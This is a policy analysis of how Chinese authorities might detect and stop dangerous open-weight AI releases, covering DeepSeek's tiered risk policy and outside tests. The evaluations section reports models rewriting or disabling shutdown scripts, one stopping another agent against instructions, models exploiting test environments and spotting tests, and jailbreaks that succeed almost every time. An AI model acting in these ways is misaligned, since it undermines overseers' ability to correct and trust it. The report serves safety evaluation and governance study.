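In early 2026 officials had to deal with OpenClaw, a risky open-source AI agent whose author, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, was outside their reach. The agent handles email, calendars and other tasks, and needs broad access to the user's files. Chinese users adopted it so quickly that running it became known as "raising lobsters", after its mascot.

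On 5 February the industry ministry warned about badly configured copies of OpenClaw, as StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks* reported. On 10 March an emergency response team under the Cyberspace Administration of China added that attackers could take over entire systems, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don’ts" for users, listed in Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). A week later the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual.

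The only reported restrictions on OpenClaw applied to the state's own computers. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to two million yuan for OpenClaw applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said that regulators usually respond very fast to new technologies but that the adoption of agents was "still outpacing them".

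Official policy continued to favour adoption. A state database recorded 111 OpenClaw flaws in two weeks of April, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026). In May, three agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) listed loss of control over an agent's behaviour among the risks, but also repeated the government's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

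Officials might respond to a model already in circulation as they did to OpenClaw, by warning users, protecting government networks and letting businesses keep using it. They might be stricter with a model that is good at hacking, because criminals could use it to attack people who don't use it themselves, whereas careless OpenClaw users mostly endanger themselves and their employers.

### How close are these cases to a release of weights?

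| Case | Warning beforehand | Who acted | Tool | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing, November 2018 | None known, beyond the 2003 guidelines | Health and science authorities, then a court | Stop order, prison, later a new crime | After the births |
| Ant, November 2020 | Summons the day before | Financial regulators and the Shanghai exchange | Suspended listing | Two days before trading |
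| Didi, July 2021 | Reported advice to wait | CAC | Security review, app removal, fine | Two days after listing |
| Log4j, December 2021 | General reporting rule | Industry ministry | Six-month suspension from a partnership | After the flaw was public |
| Rare earths, April 2025 | No notice period | MOFCOM | Export licences | Two days after US tariffs |
| OpenClaw, February–March 2026 | First public warning in February | Industry ministry, CAC, state security | Guidance, limits on state computers | After wide adoption |

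Once officials noticed a problem, they usually acted in less than two weeks. Ant's listing was suspended ten days after Ma's speech, and news of the penalty over Log4j came thirteen days after the ministry's first report of the flaw. At that pace, officials could have acted in the twelve days between the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the date Moonshot had set for releasing its weights, but only if they had learned of a danger at the start.

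Chinese authorities stopped Ant Group's listing in time largely because its shares could not trade until a Chinese exchange opened trading. They had similar control over magnet exports, which must pass through customs, and over chatbots in 2023, which needed approval before opening to the public. Didi did not need a Chinese official's cooperation at the last step of its New York listing, and He Jiankui did not need it to create gene-edited babies. A developer uploading weights to Hugging Face does not need it either.

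Most of the damage in these cases could be repaired. Ant returned its investors' money, Didi delisted, and magnet shipments resumed. The birth of the gene-edited children and the publication of the Log4j flaw could not be undone, and the authorities learned of both too late to prevent them. Two cases are weak evidence, and in neither did the people responsible tell the authorities in advance, whereas a famous laboratory that announces its release date is easier to stop.

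Ant and Didi were both national successes, so fame alone doesn't protect a company. But by the time officials moved against them, many in the government thought large internet platforms had too much power over lending and personal data. DeepSeek and its competitors have a better claim to official protection, because their models help China compete with the United States despite American limits on chip sales. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi in February 2025.

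Stopping Ant cost investors a lot of money but did little to weaken China against its main rival. Officials might fear that withholding a flagship model would put the country at a disadvantage in that rivalry. None of the six cases shows whether the leadership would accept that disadvantage for the sake of safety. The blocked sale of Manus doesn't show it either, since keeping the company Chinese served both security and national ambition.

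### The cases that never became famous

All these cases are well known because Beijing intervened. Several hundred companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2020, nearly all without a last-minute suspension. More than thirty Chinese companies listed in the United States in the first half of 2021, and the CAC publicly opened reviews of only three of them that July.

Officials sometimes waited while a danger grew. For years they let online peer-to-peer lending expand with hardly any rules, partly because they saw it as useful financial innovation. One platform, Ezubao, took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 investors before police acted against it around the end of 2015. National rules followed in August 2016, and the last platforms shut only in 2020. The Ant case alone would give a much more flattering picture of how Chinese financial regulators deal with risk.

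Quiet interventions are also missing from the record, because from outside they look like a company's own decisions. The famous cases are therefore reasonable evidence of which methods Beijing uses and how fast it can act, but poor evidence of how often it does. The open-weight releases it allowed are better evidence of that. The most striking is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai was free to publish despite the model's strong hacking abilities.

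## How would officials learn that a model is dangerous?

Before a Chinese developer uploads a model's weights, most of the evidence of its dangers is in the developer's own test results. No published Chinese rule appears to require the developer to send those results to a ministry or submit an unreleased model for testing. Officials can request the results and the model, or have someone test the hosted version, but they first need a reason to suspect a problem. Even the developer may learn of a danger late, as Z.ai did when GLM-5.3's hacking skills grew faster than it had expected.

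### Who tests Chinese models?

The tests that the CAC requires for a chatbot filing mostly check political and other sensitive content, so they would reveal little about whether a model could help with hacking or weapons. But China has organisations that could run more suitable tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, trains large models and so has the staff and computing power to examine other developers' models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks for commercial models.

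Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University. It seems to have done more to represent China in international discussions than to test models, and it has no known power to demand a model from a company.

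Concordia AI, a private safety organisation, runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and developers can also hire Concordia directly. Another private group, Fangcun AI, has core members from Tsinghua University. Both groups published tests of DeepSeek models in autumn 2026, but only after DeepSeek had released the models.

The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. No Chinese body is publicly known to have such an agreement with DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, though private arrangements may exist. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance close to CAICT. They promised to test their models for risks, but the commitments don't oblige them to report the results to the state.

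Chinese developers have also published less about dangerous capabilities than their American competitors. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly finished an evaluation of frontier risks, but that its scope and timing were unknown. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese companies kept such results private because the authorities were watchful about AI's dangers and the companies didn't want to damage market confidence. If so, officials' concern about AI may make it harder for them to learn that a particular model is dangerous.

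METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published policies for handling dangerous capabilities, none of them Chinese. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one.

The 2023 science ethics rules come closest to creating a duty to report. An organisation that sets up an ethics committee must register it on a national platform within 30 days and report on the committee's work every year. If a project is on the official list of sensitive activities, the organisation must also ask a local or sectoral authority to arrange a review by outside experts, so officials would hear of the project before it got final approval. But the list does not include hacking or weapons expertise, so having those capabilities would not subject a general-purpose model to this review.

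European officials may have a stronger legal right to early notice than Chinese officials do. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that they will. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe must notify the Commission but has no similar duty to the CAC. Chinese officials may now learn of a coming release through MOFCOM's export registration, although the form doesn't require safety tests.

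### Red lines from Shanghai

If officials obtained a model's test results, they would need a way to decide whether the results were bad enough to stop a release. The most developed Chinese proposal is the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025. It is separate from the AI Safety Governance Framework that TC260 issues under the CAC's direction.

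The first edition sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A red line marks an outcome that a developer must not allow, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. Evaluators judge how close a model comes to these lines by looking at its abilities, who might misuse it and where it will run. For instance, a model that can write malware is more worrying if it has internet access and criminals can obtain it.

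The framework then sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework gives this advice to developers and doesn't say a ministry should enforce it.

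In the summer of 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models. It found none in the red zone, and none had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone. The cyber result is now badly out of date, since a year later GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. But the exercise shows that a state-backed laboratory can test for these dangers when it has access to the models.

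*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight releases in China, the United States, Britain and the European Union, found no widely adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It recommended tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. DeepSeek adopted its own tiers ten months later.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are also the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews.

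DeepSeek assesses hosted access and open weights separately, so a model can pass for one and fail for the other. For each of the four risk areas, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then places the new model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
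| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

DeepSeek must test every open-weight candidate in all four areas without the service's guardrails, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The tests measure propensity as well as ability, because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. But a low propensity gives little protection against misuse once the weights are public, because a criminal can retrain the model to comply.

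Under the policy, evaluators also estimate how likely and severe each kind of harm would be, and state how uncertain they are. They must also record the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk, according to 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*.

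DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons. They come from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews reports that the staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But the committee that decides includes people from the product and model teams, who have obvious reasons to want a release. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

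Published accounts of the policy mention no role for the state, such as a seat on the committee, and no duty to warn a ministry about an L3 model or wait for its answer. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each general-purpose model that summarises the test results and the reasons for the release. Officials who rely on the card would learn about the dangers at the same time as everyone else.

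Even so, the policy could help a regulator who is already suspicious. DeepSeek now has to keep an internal record of the safety margin for any L3 model whose weights it publishes, and an inspector could ask to see that record. Before the policy, the inspector might not have known what to ask for, or the company might not have written anything down. The record may still be hard to judge because, according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits.

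### One model in three tiers

Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how the tiers in DeepSeek's policy would work, although the policy doesn't bind Moonshot. Suppose that a model's tier for cyberattacks depended only on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, and that the strongest open-weight model was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on that test.

The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained with material on cyberattacks scored 90.5%, so it would be in L2 at least. If the best closed model scored 95%, Moonshot's model would stay in L2, and the company would have to compare it with the company's red lines, add safeguards that survive the release of the weights, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval. If the best closed model scored only 90%, Moonshot's model would be in L3, and the company could not publish the weights without documenting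 a safety margin.

The version Moonshot released, without that material, scored 81%. It would be in L1 for cyberattacks, which would not require the committee's approval. Moonshot would still have to check the other three areas. If the model matched the best open-weight model in biology, for example, it would be in L2 for biology and the release would need the committee's approval.

Separate tiers for each area make sense because a model's overall rank can hide a dangerous skill in one of them. For example, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an article on the IT news site it-daily.net, described DeepSeek's August update to its flagship model as middling on general benchmarks but impressive at detecting security flaws.

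But the lowest tier can include some alarming models. A model that exploits 81% of the real software flaws in a test would be a powerful tool for an attacker, yet it would be in L1 only because a slightly better tool was already freely available. A developer could also weaken a model just enough to score just below the threshold and avoid the committee, while leaving most of the danger in place.

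### How rivals move the line

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that solves 85 of 100 hacking tasks when the best open-weight model solves 80. The model is in L2, and the committee starts to consider it. A week later, another company publishes the weights of a model that solves 88. DeepSeek's model hasn't changed, but it is now in L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval for its hacking skill.

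DeepSeek could reasonably reply that withholding its model would now achieve little, since attackers can download the rival's. This argument concerns marginal risk, the extra harm that a release makes possible compared with what is already available. It is strongest when the two models have similar skills and cost about the same to run. It is weaker if DeepSeek's model is much smaller, because many more people could afford to use it. It is also weaker if the two models are good at finding different flaws, which may be true even when their average scores are the same.

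The larger problem is that every developer can reason this way. Each company that releases a slightly better model than the last one raises the threshold for the others, so a model that would have needed the committee's approval in spring may not need it in autumn. The best closed models also improve, so an L3 model that DeepSeek holds back could become an L2 model a few months later without any change to its weights. The threshold might also fall if American companies kept their best models from the public and DeepSeek counted only models that anyone can use through an API.

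The red lines are meant to prevent this drift, since a red line describes an unacceptable outcome and doesn't depend on what competitors have released. However, the policy calls for a red-line analysis only in L2 and L3. If the best open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model would still be in L1, so the policy wouldn't call for the analysis. The ordinary safety assessment or the requirement to record cumulative risk might catch the problem, but DeepSeek hasn't said how much weight cumulative risk carries.

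A government that wanted a firm limit would therefore have to set one itself. It could, for example, forbid companies to publish any model that can complete an attack on a well-defended network without human help. That limit would stay the same whatever Moonshot or Z.ai had released, although testers would have to agree on what counts as a well-defended network.

### What outside testers found in DeepSeek's models

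Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most thorough published Chinese test of a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

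The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas Concordia AI examined, which would have put it in L1 throughout. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

In biology, the model scored higher than human baselines on some benchmarks. Concordia AI concluded that it might make certain risky work easier, such as troubleshooting laboratory experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. These results aren't evidence that the model could guide a novice to a working weapon, because benchmarks mostly test knowledge, and making a weapon also requires materials and practical skill. The model also knew a good deal of chemistry, though it wasn't the strongest model tested in that subject.

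The result that attracted the most attention was that the model rewrote shutdown scripts 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. But the model showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, so the result is stronger evidence of a troubling tendency than of an imminent escape.

A month earlier, Fangcun AI had found something similar in a different model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI put the model through 34 evaluations. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a longer task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

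The two groups used different models and methods, so it may be a coincidence that their figures, 39% and 40%, are so close. How they lowered those figures matters more for open weights. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can add an instruction to permit shutdown, but they would have to build or obtain guardrails separately. A careless user may do neither, and a malicious user may want the model to resist shutdown.

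Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI found that guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. But people who download a published model don't get those guardrails with it.

An earlier version of the model did even worse. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill got past V4 Pro's built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. The tests covered cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One jailbreak already published for the previous model worked unchanged.

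The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed its general capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. Together, these results suggest that DeepSeek's flagship was easy to misuse but less capable than the best available models. An official who read them in November would have had good reason to ask for better safeguards, but much less reason to forbid a release.

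### Dangers that tests can miss

Both Chinese groups reported that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its shutdown tests and urged caution in interpreting the results. An official can't tell from the 40% figure alone whether it is too low because the models behaved better than they would in normal use, or too high because they treated the test as a game and played a rebellious machine.

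Scores for ability can also be too high or too low. Concordia AI noticed that the model sometimes searched for the answers or exploited flaws in the test environment, which could make it look more skilled than it was. A model that refuses a hacking task may look unable to do it. Concordia AI checked its records for both problems, but a ministry that received only a summary of a company's own tests might not know whether anyone had done the same.

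The most important gap in the tests is probably that they don't cover retraining. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI both tested models through an API, which shows how a model behaves as its developer built it. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, or to get better at a particular kind of attack. DeepSeek's policy requires turning off the service's guardrails, but that doesn't imitate either kind of retraining. Published accounts of the policy don't mention DeepSeek retraining a model for misuse before testing it.

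Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then measured the result. This kind of test gives a much better estimate of what a capable attacker could do with the weights. It requires a lot of computing power and expertise, and it can't account for techniques that people discover after the release. A Chinese ministry without those resources could ask Shanghai AI Laboratory to run the test if the developer handed over the weights.

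Further training more than doubled Kimi K3's score on Moonshot's exploitation test. Officials would therefore have learned little from an accurate test of K3 before its release about how capable further training could make it.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued that DeepSeek's V3.2 model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but that the company should have tested it anyway, because developers need to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold before they publish it. This seems right, and it also means that past harmless releases should not reassure officials much, because any new model could be the first to cross the threshold.

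### Whose findings would officials believe?

Foreign governments have tested Chinese models more publicly than Beijing has, but Chinese officials have reasons to discount the results. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips. Officials may suspect CAISI of belittling a competitor when it reports that a Chinese model is eight months behind. When it reports that GLM-5.3 has the strongest cyber capability of any open-weight model it has evaluated, they may think it is trying to frighten customers away, or they may take pride in the result. Anthropic, which has also tested Chinese models, competes with the companies that make them and has publicly accused several of copying its own.

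The findings could still be right despite these suspicions. A Chinese laboratory could check most of them within days if the model were already available through an API. It could check them more thoroughly with the weights, but once those are public, it is too late to halt the release. A warning from abroad would therefore be most useful if it arrived while the developer offered only hosted access and a Chinese body was ready to repeat the test at once.

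Concordia AI and Fangcun AI would be harder to dismiss as hostile foreigners, and each has publicly criticised a famous Chinese company. A developer might still object that their tests were unrealistic, and both groups have less influence in Beijing than a ministry's own institute. The most persuasive evidence would probably be a demonstration by a state laboratory or an admission by the developer.

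Such evidence might not arrive in time. DeepSeek released V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August, and Concordia AI published its assessment more than three months later. Fangcun AI's findings on V4.1-Flash were in the news eleven days after the model came out. If Fangcun AI had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same speed and found something alarming, officials would have had about one day left in Moonshot's twelve-day window to read the report, decide whether they believed it and call the company.

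## What danger or incident would outweigh the value of openness to Beijing?

Even if officials learned in time that a model was dangerous, they might let the developer publish it. Open weights bring China customers, influence abroad and some relief from American limits on chips, and officials would have to judge the danger worse than losing part of those benefits. No official has said publicly how serious the danger would have to be. The best available guide to the leadership's thinking is a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026.

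### Openness and control in Xi's speech

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time when it opened in Shanghai on 17 July. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) first urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI must be "secure and controllable", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he added that because AI is advancing so fast, the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

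Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reads the line on open source in Xi's speech as a restatement of existing policy, since a 2023 Chinese initiative contained a very similar one (*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, 2026). He had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership was fully committed, because open models are China's biggest selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to other countries. Xi also quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change. Sheehan thought this might mean that the policy would change if the technology did, though he admits he could be reading too much into it.

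The words about control are harder to interpret. The Chinese term for "security" also means "safety", and officials have used "controllable" to mean state control over technology, human control over AI, or control of industrial machinery. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American organisation that warns about superintelligent AI, takes Xi to mean that AI could escape human control. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But she doubts that it shows Chinese leaders share foreign safety researchers' worries about models with aims of their own.

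When the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed its export controls in October, it borrowed Xi's second point almost phrase by phrase. Its stated aims were "reinforcing the security bottom line, preventing misuse and abuse" and keeping AI under human control, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). But the same draft promised open-source releases an automatic licence, so officials evidently see no contradiction between Xi's warnings and letting most releases go ahead.

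### Development and security

Xi's two points follow the standard pairing of development and security in Chinese policy. Webster traces it to Xi's declaration in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, the state is to give the two equal emphasis. Xi paired them again at a Politburo meeting in 2025, calling for superiority in AI and better monitoring of its risks, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

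An official can't use the pairing alone to decide what to do about a particular model, partly because there are also security arguments for publishing it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) points out that Chinese banks, ministries and military units can run downloaded models offline on secret data, without sending it to a supplier or risking being cut off by one.

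*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the balance between openness and danger has shifted in cycles since 2017, depending on how leaders saw China's technological and economic position. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the DigiChina forum that officials treated the safety of general models as a distant problem while those models were weak, and take it more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier. On 8 July, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) considered an escalation in his tone. If Lu is right, officials might worry in 2027 about a model as risky as one they ignored in 2024.

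### What a halt would cost

Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on it. Beijing also uses open models to win goodwill in poorer countries. Its new World AI Cooperation Organization had 29 countries signed up as founding members by July. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes this as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap open alternatives.

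Open weights also help China cope with American chip controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, Cheung and Wang report. A developer short of chips can publish its weights and let customers run the model on their own hardware. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to the published models, making it easier for developers to do without Nvidia. And a product manager at Zhipu (Z.ai) said openness was the only way into the American market, because customers there would not trust a Chinese company's API.

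However, China would suffer most of these losses only if it gave up open weights altogether. It would lose much less by holding back one flagship, since everyone could keep using the earlier models and the developer could still publish a smaller one, as Alibaba did with Qwen4. The loss would grow if foreign customers concluded that Beijing might withhold every future flagship, but a single delay probably wouldn't persuade them of that. Officials could therefore block one model over a danger far too small to justify a general ban.

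### How Mythos changed the discussion

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 after using it to find old, unnoticed flaws in widely used software, including OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company later released two successors, Mythos 5 and, for the general public, Fable 5. On 12 June, days after their release, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using either model.

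Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only trusted American organisations could use Mythos. Accounts of the reason differ. RANE ties the decision to an Amazon report that researchers had got past Mythos 5's guardrails, while the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* mentions a hacking incident linked to China, and both could have played a part.

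Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington would use Mythos against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the large Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. Fear of Mythos is a reason to build a strong hacking model, but not to publish one. A government that wanted such a model for defence or espionage might prefer to keep it secret, at least until Chinese companies had fixed the flaws it found.

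The June controls also supported the case for openness by showing that Washington could cut off foreign users of an American model overnight, whereas nobody can switch off a model that users have downloaded. But the controls also gave Beijing a precedent for treating its best models as national assets. MOFCOM's talks with AI companies about export limits began around the time of the American order or soon after.

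But the discussion began before the order. In May, legal experts at a roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court proposed different rules for different levels of open-source technology. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University wanted a simple filing for basic technology, a security assessment and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no open release of technology that bears on national security. Mythos may have influenced the roundtable, since Anthropic had announced it the month before. The June controls probably made an existing idea more urgent and easier to defend.

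### Six possible triggers

Officials are more likely to stop a release if the harm would fall on China and if they could trace it to the model. The possible triggers differ a good deal on both counts.

| Possible trigger | Who would be harmed first | How visible the model's role would be |
|---|---|---|
| Help to dissidents | The Party | Fairly visible on monitored Chinese platforms |
| Cyberattacks | Chinese businesses, hospitals and ministries, or foreign ones | Often hidden, because the attacker runs the model privately |
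| Biological misuse | People in any country | Clear in a laboratory demonstration, unclear after an outbreak |
| Loss of control | Whoever runs the model, then owners of systems it reaches | Clear if the operator keeps records and reports the incident |
| Loss of a strategic lead | Chinese developers and the state | Lead visible in rankings, copying harder to prove |
| Foreign pressure | Developers that lose markets, chips or investors | Obvious, because a foreign government makes the threat |

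### Help to dissidents

Webster doubts the common view that the Party would stop open releases once a model could help its opponents organise. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience must use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, so the authorities could probably trace the effort whether or not AI had helped. The political training in Chinese models and the cost of running the largest ones would also hinder opponents. If discontent were strong enough to overwhelm the police, the Party would be in danger with or without AI.

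Chinese officials care about political content. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergencies involving generative AI dealt mainly with content risks. But the officials' rules concentrate on services inside China, where they can block a chatbot or punish the company that runs it.

Political content seems much more likely to get a chatbot suspended than to stop a release of weights. Dissidents don't need a flagship model, since an activist with modest skills could retrain a small one to criticise the Party and run it on a laptop. The leadership might block a release out of fear, without waiting for proof that such a model had helped anyone organise. But activists abroad can already use American models to write whatever they like, so withholding a Chinese model would deprive them of very little.

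### Attacks on Chinese networks

Webster thinks it "entirely possible" that cyberattacks would turn Beijing against a release. Criminals or hostile governments could use a Chinese model against Chinese systems. If they used it to cause a disaster abroad, China could face recriminations like those over Covid. A Lawfare article similarly predicts that some hacking with open Chinese models will make the Party look bad and lead to regulation.

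Chinese officials have been more specific about this danger than about most others. They worried about Mythos in private, and MOFCOM warned publicly in October about malicious groups obtaining technology that writes harmful code. According to Cheung and Wang, Huang Li, a Chinese scholar with funding from a major state research programme, has proposed a list of models that companies would be barred from publishing. The list would include any model whose weights could be used to find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, that rule would cover nearly every current flagship model.

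Webster also gives reasons why Beijing might tolerate more risk than outsiders expect. China was already very vulnerable to espionage and sabotage by the United States, and American agencies don't need a Chinese model to attack it. Chinese defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws. An attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model, and Anthropic had expert staff and enormous resources when it used Mythos to find alarming flaws. Webster asks whether anyone has the skill, computers and motive to attack China and lacks only a better open model.

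Ransomware gangs are a plausible answer. They have a motive to attack any organisation that will pay, and they can rent computing power. With downloaded weights, they wouldn't have to worry about a company closing their accounts. Not all gangs have expert staff, but their own skill matters less as models carry out more of an attack by themselves.

The release of GLM-5.3 suggests that a high test score may not be enough to make Beijing intervene. Officials would be much more likely to act if criminals used such a model to shut down a Chinese hospital group or payment system and investigators could identify the model. Cyberattacks on China are therefore probably the most likely of the six triggers, but an actual attack would influence officials much more than a forecast of one.

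### Weaknesses in encryption

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, gives an example of a cyber capability that no government would want in a public model. The two companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

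Banks, software makers and governments all depend on encryption. A state that knew how to break a common form of it would want to read other countries' messages, protect its own, or both. A public model that could rediscover the method would undermine both aims. China's rule on software flaws shows that its authorities want to learn of such discoveries before the public does.

Delaying a release is also unusually valuable here because replacing encryption across a country takes years, while a company can often fix a software flaw in days or weeks. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, don't plan to finish switching to the newer standards until the first half of 2027. If a Chinese developer had a model that could find the same weaknesses, officials could ask it to wait until the most important Chinese systems had switched, instead of banning the model permanently.

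Such a model would be hard to recognise. Because the companies haven't published their methods or named the algorithms, a Chinese laboratory can't easily check whether a new model reaches the same result. It could have the model attack various algorithms for a month and find nothing, and an outsider with more computing power or a better idea could still succeed after the release. There is no public evidence that any Chinese model can do this yet. But Chinese officials can learn from the statement that the capability exists in American laboratories and that the US government knows about it, which gives them a reason to look for it in their own laboratories.

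### Biological misuse

A model that helped someone make a pathogen could harm people in any country, and Beijing couldn't protect China by regulating domestic chatbots. According to Shen, Mythos prompted warnings that it might lower the technical barriers to biological weapons. Huang Li's proposed list would also bar the release of models that could help people work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons.

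Investigators might never prove that a model had contributed to an outbreak. They would first have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, then find the people responsible and their computers. A laboratory demonstration would be much clearer. Webster thinks a proof of concept could "capture leaders' imaginations" and lead to new controls. If Chinese scientists showed the health ministry that novices using an open model could complete dangerous steps they had failed at before, officials would have strong evidence before anyone died.

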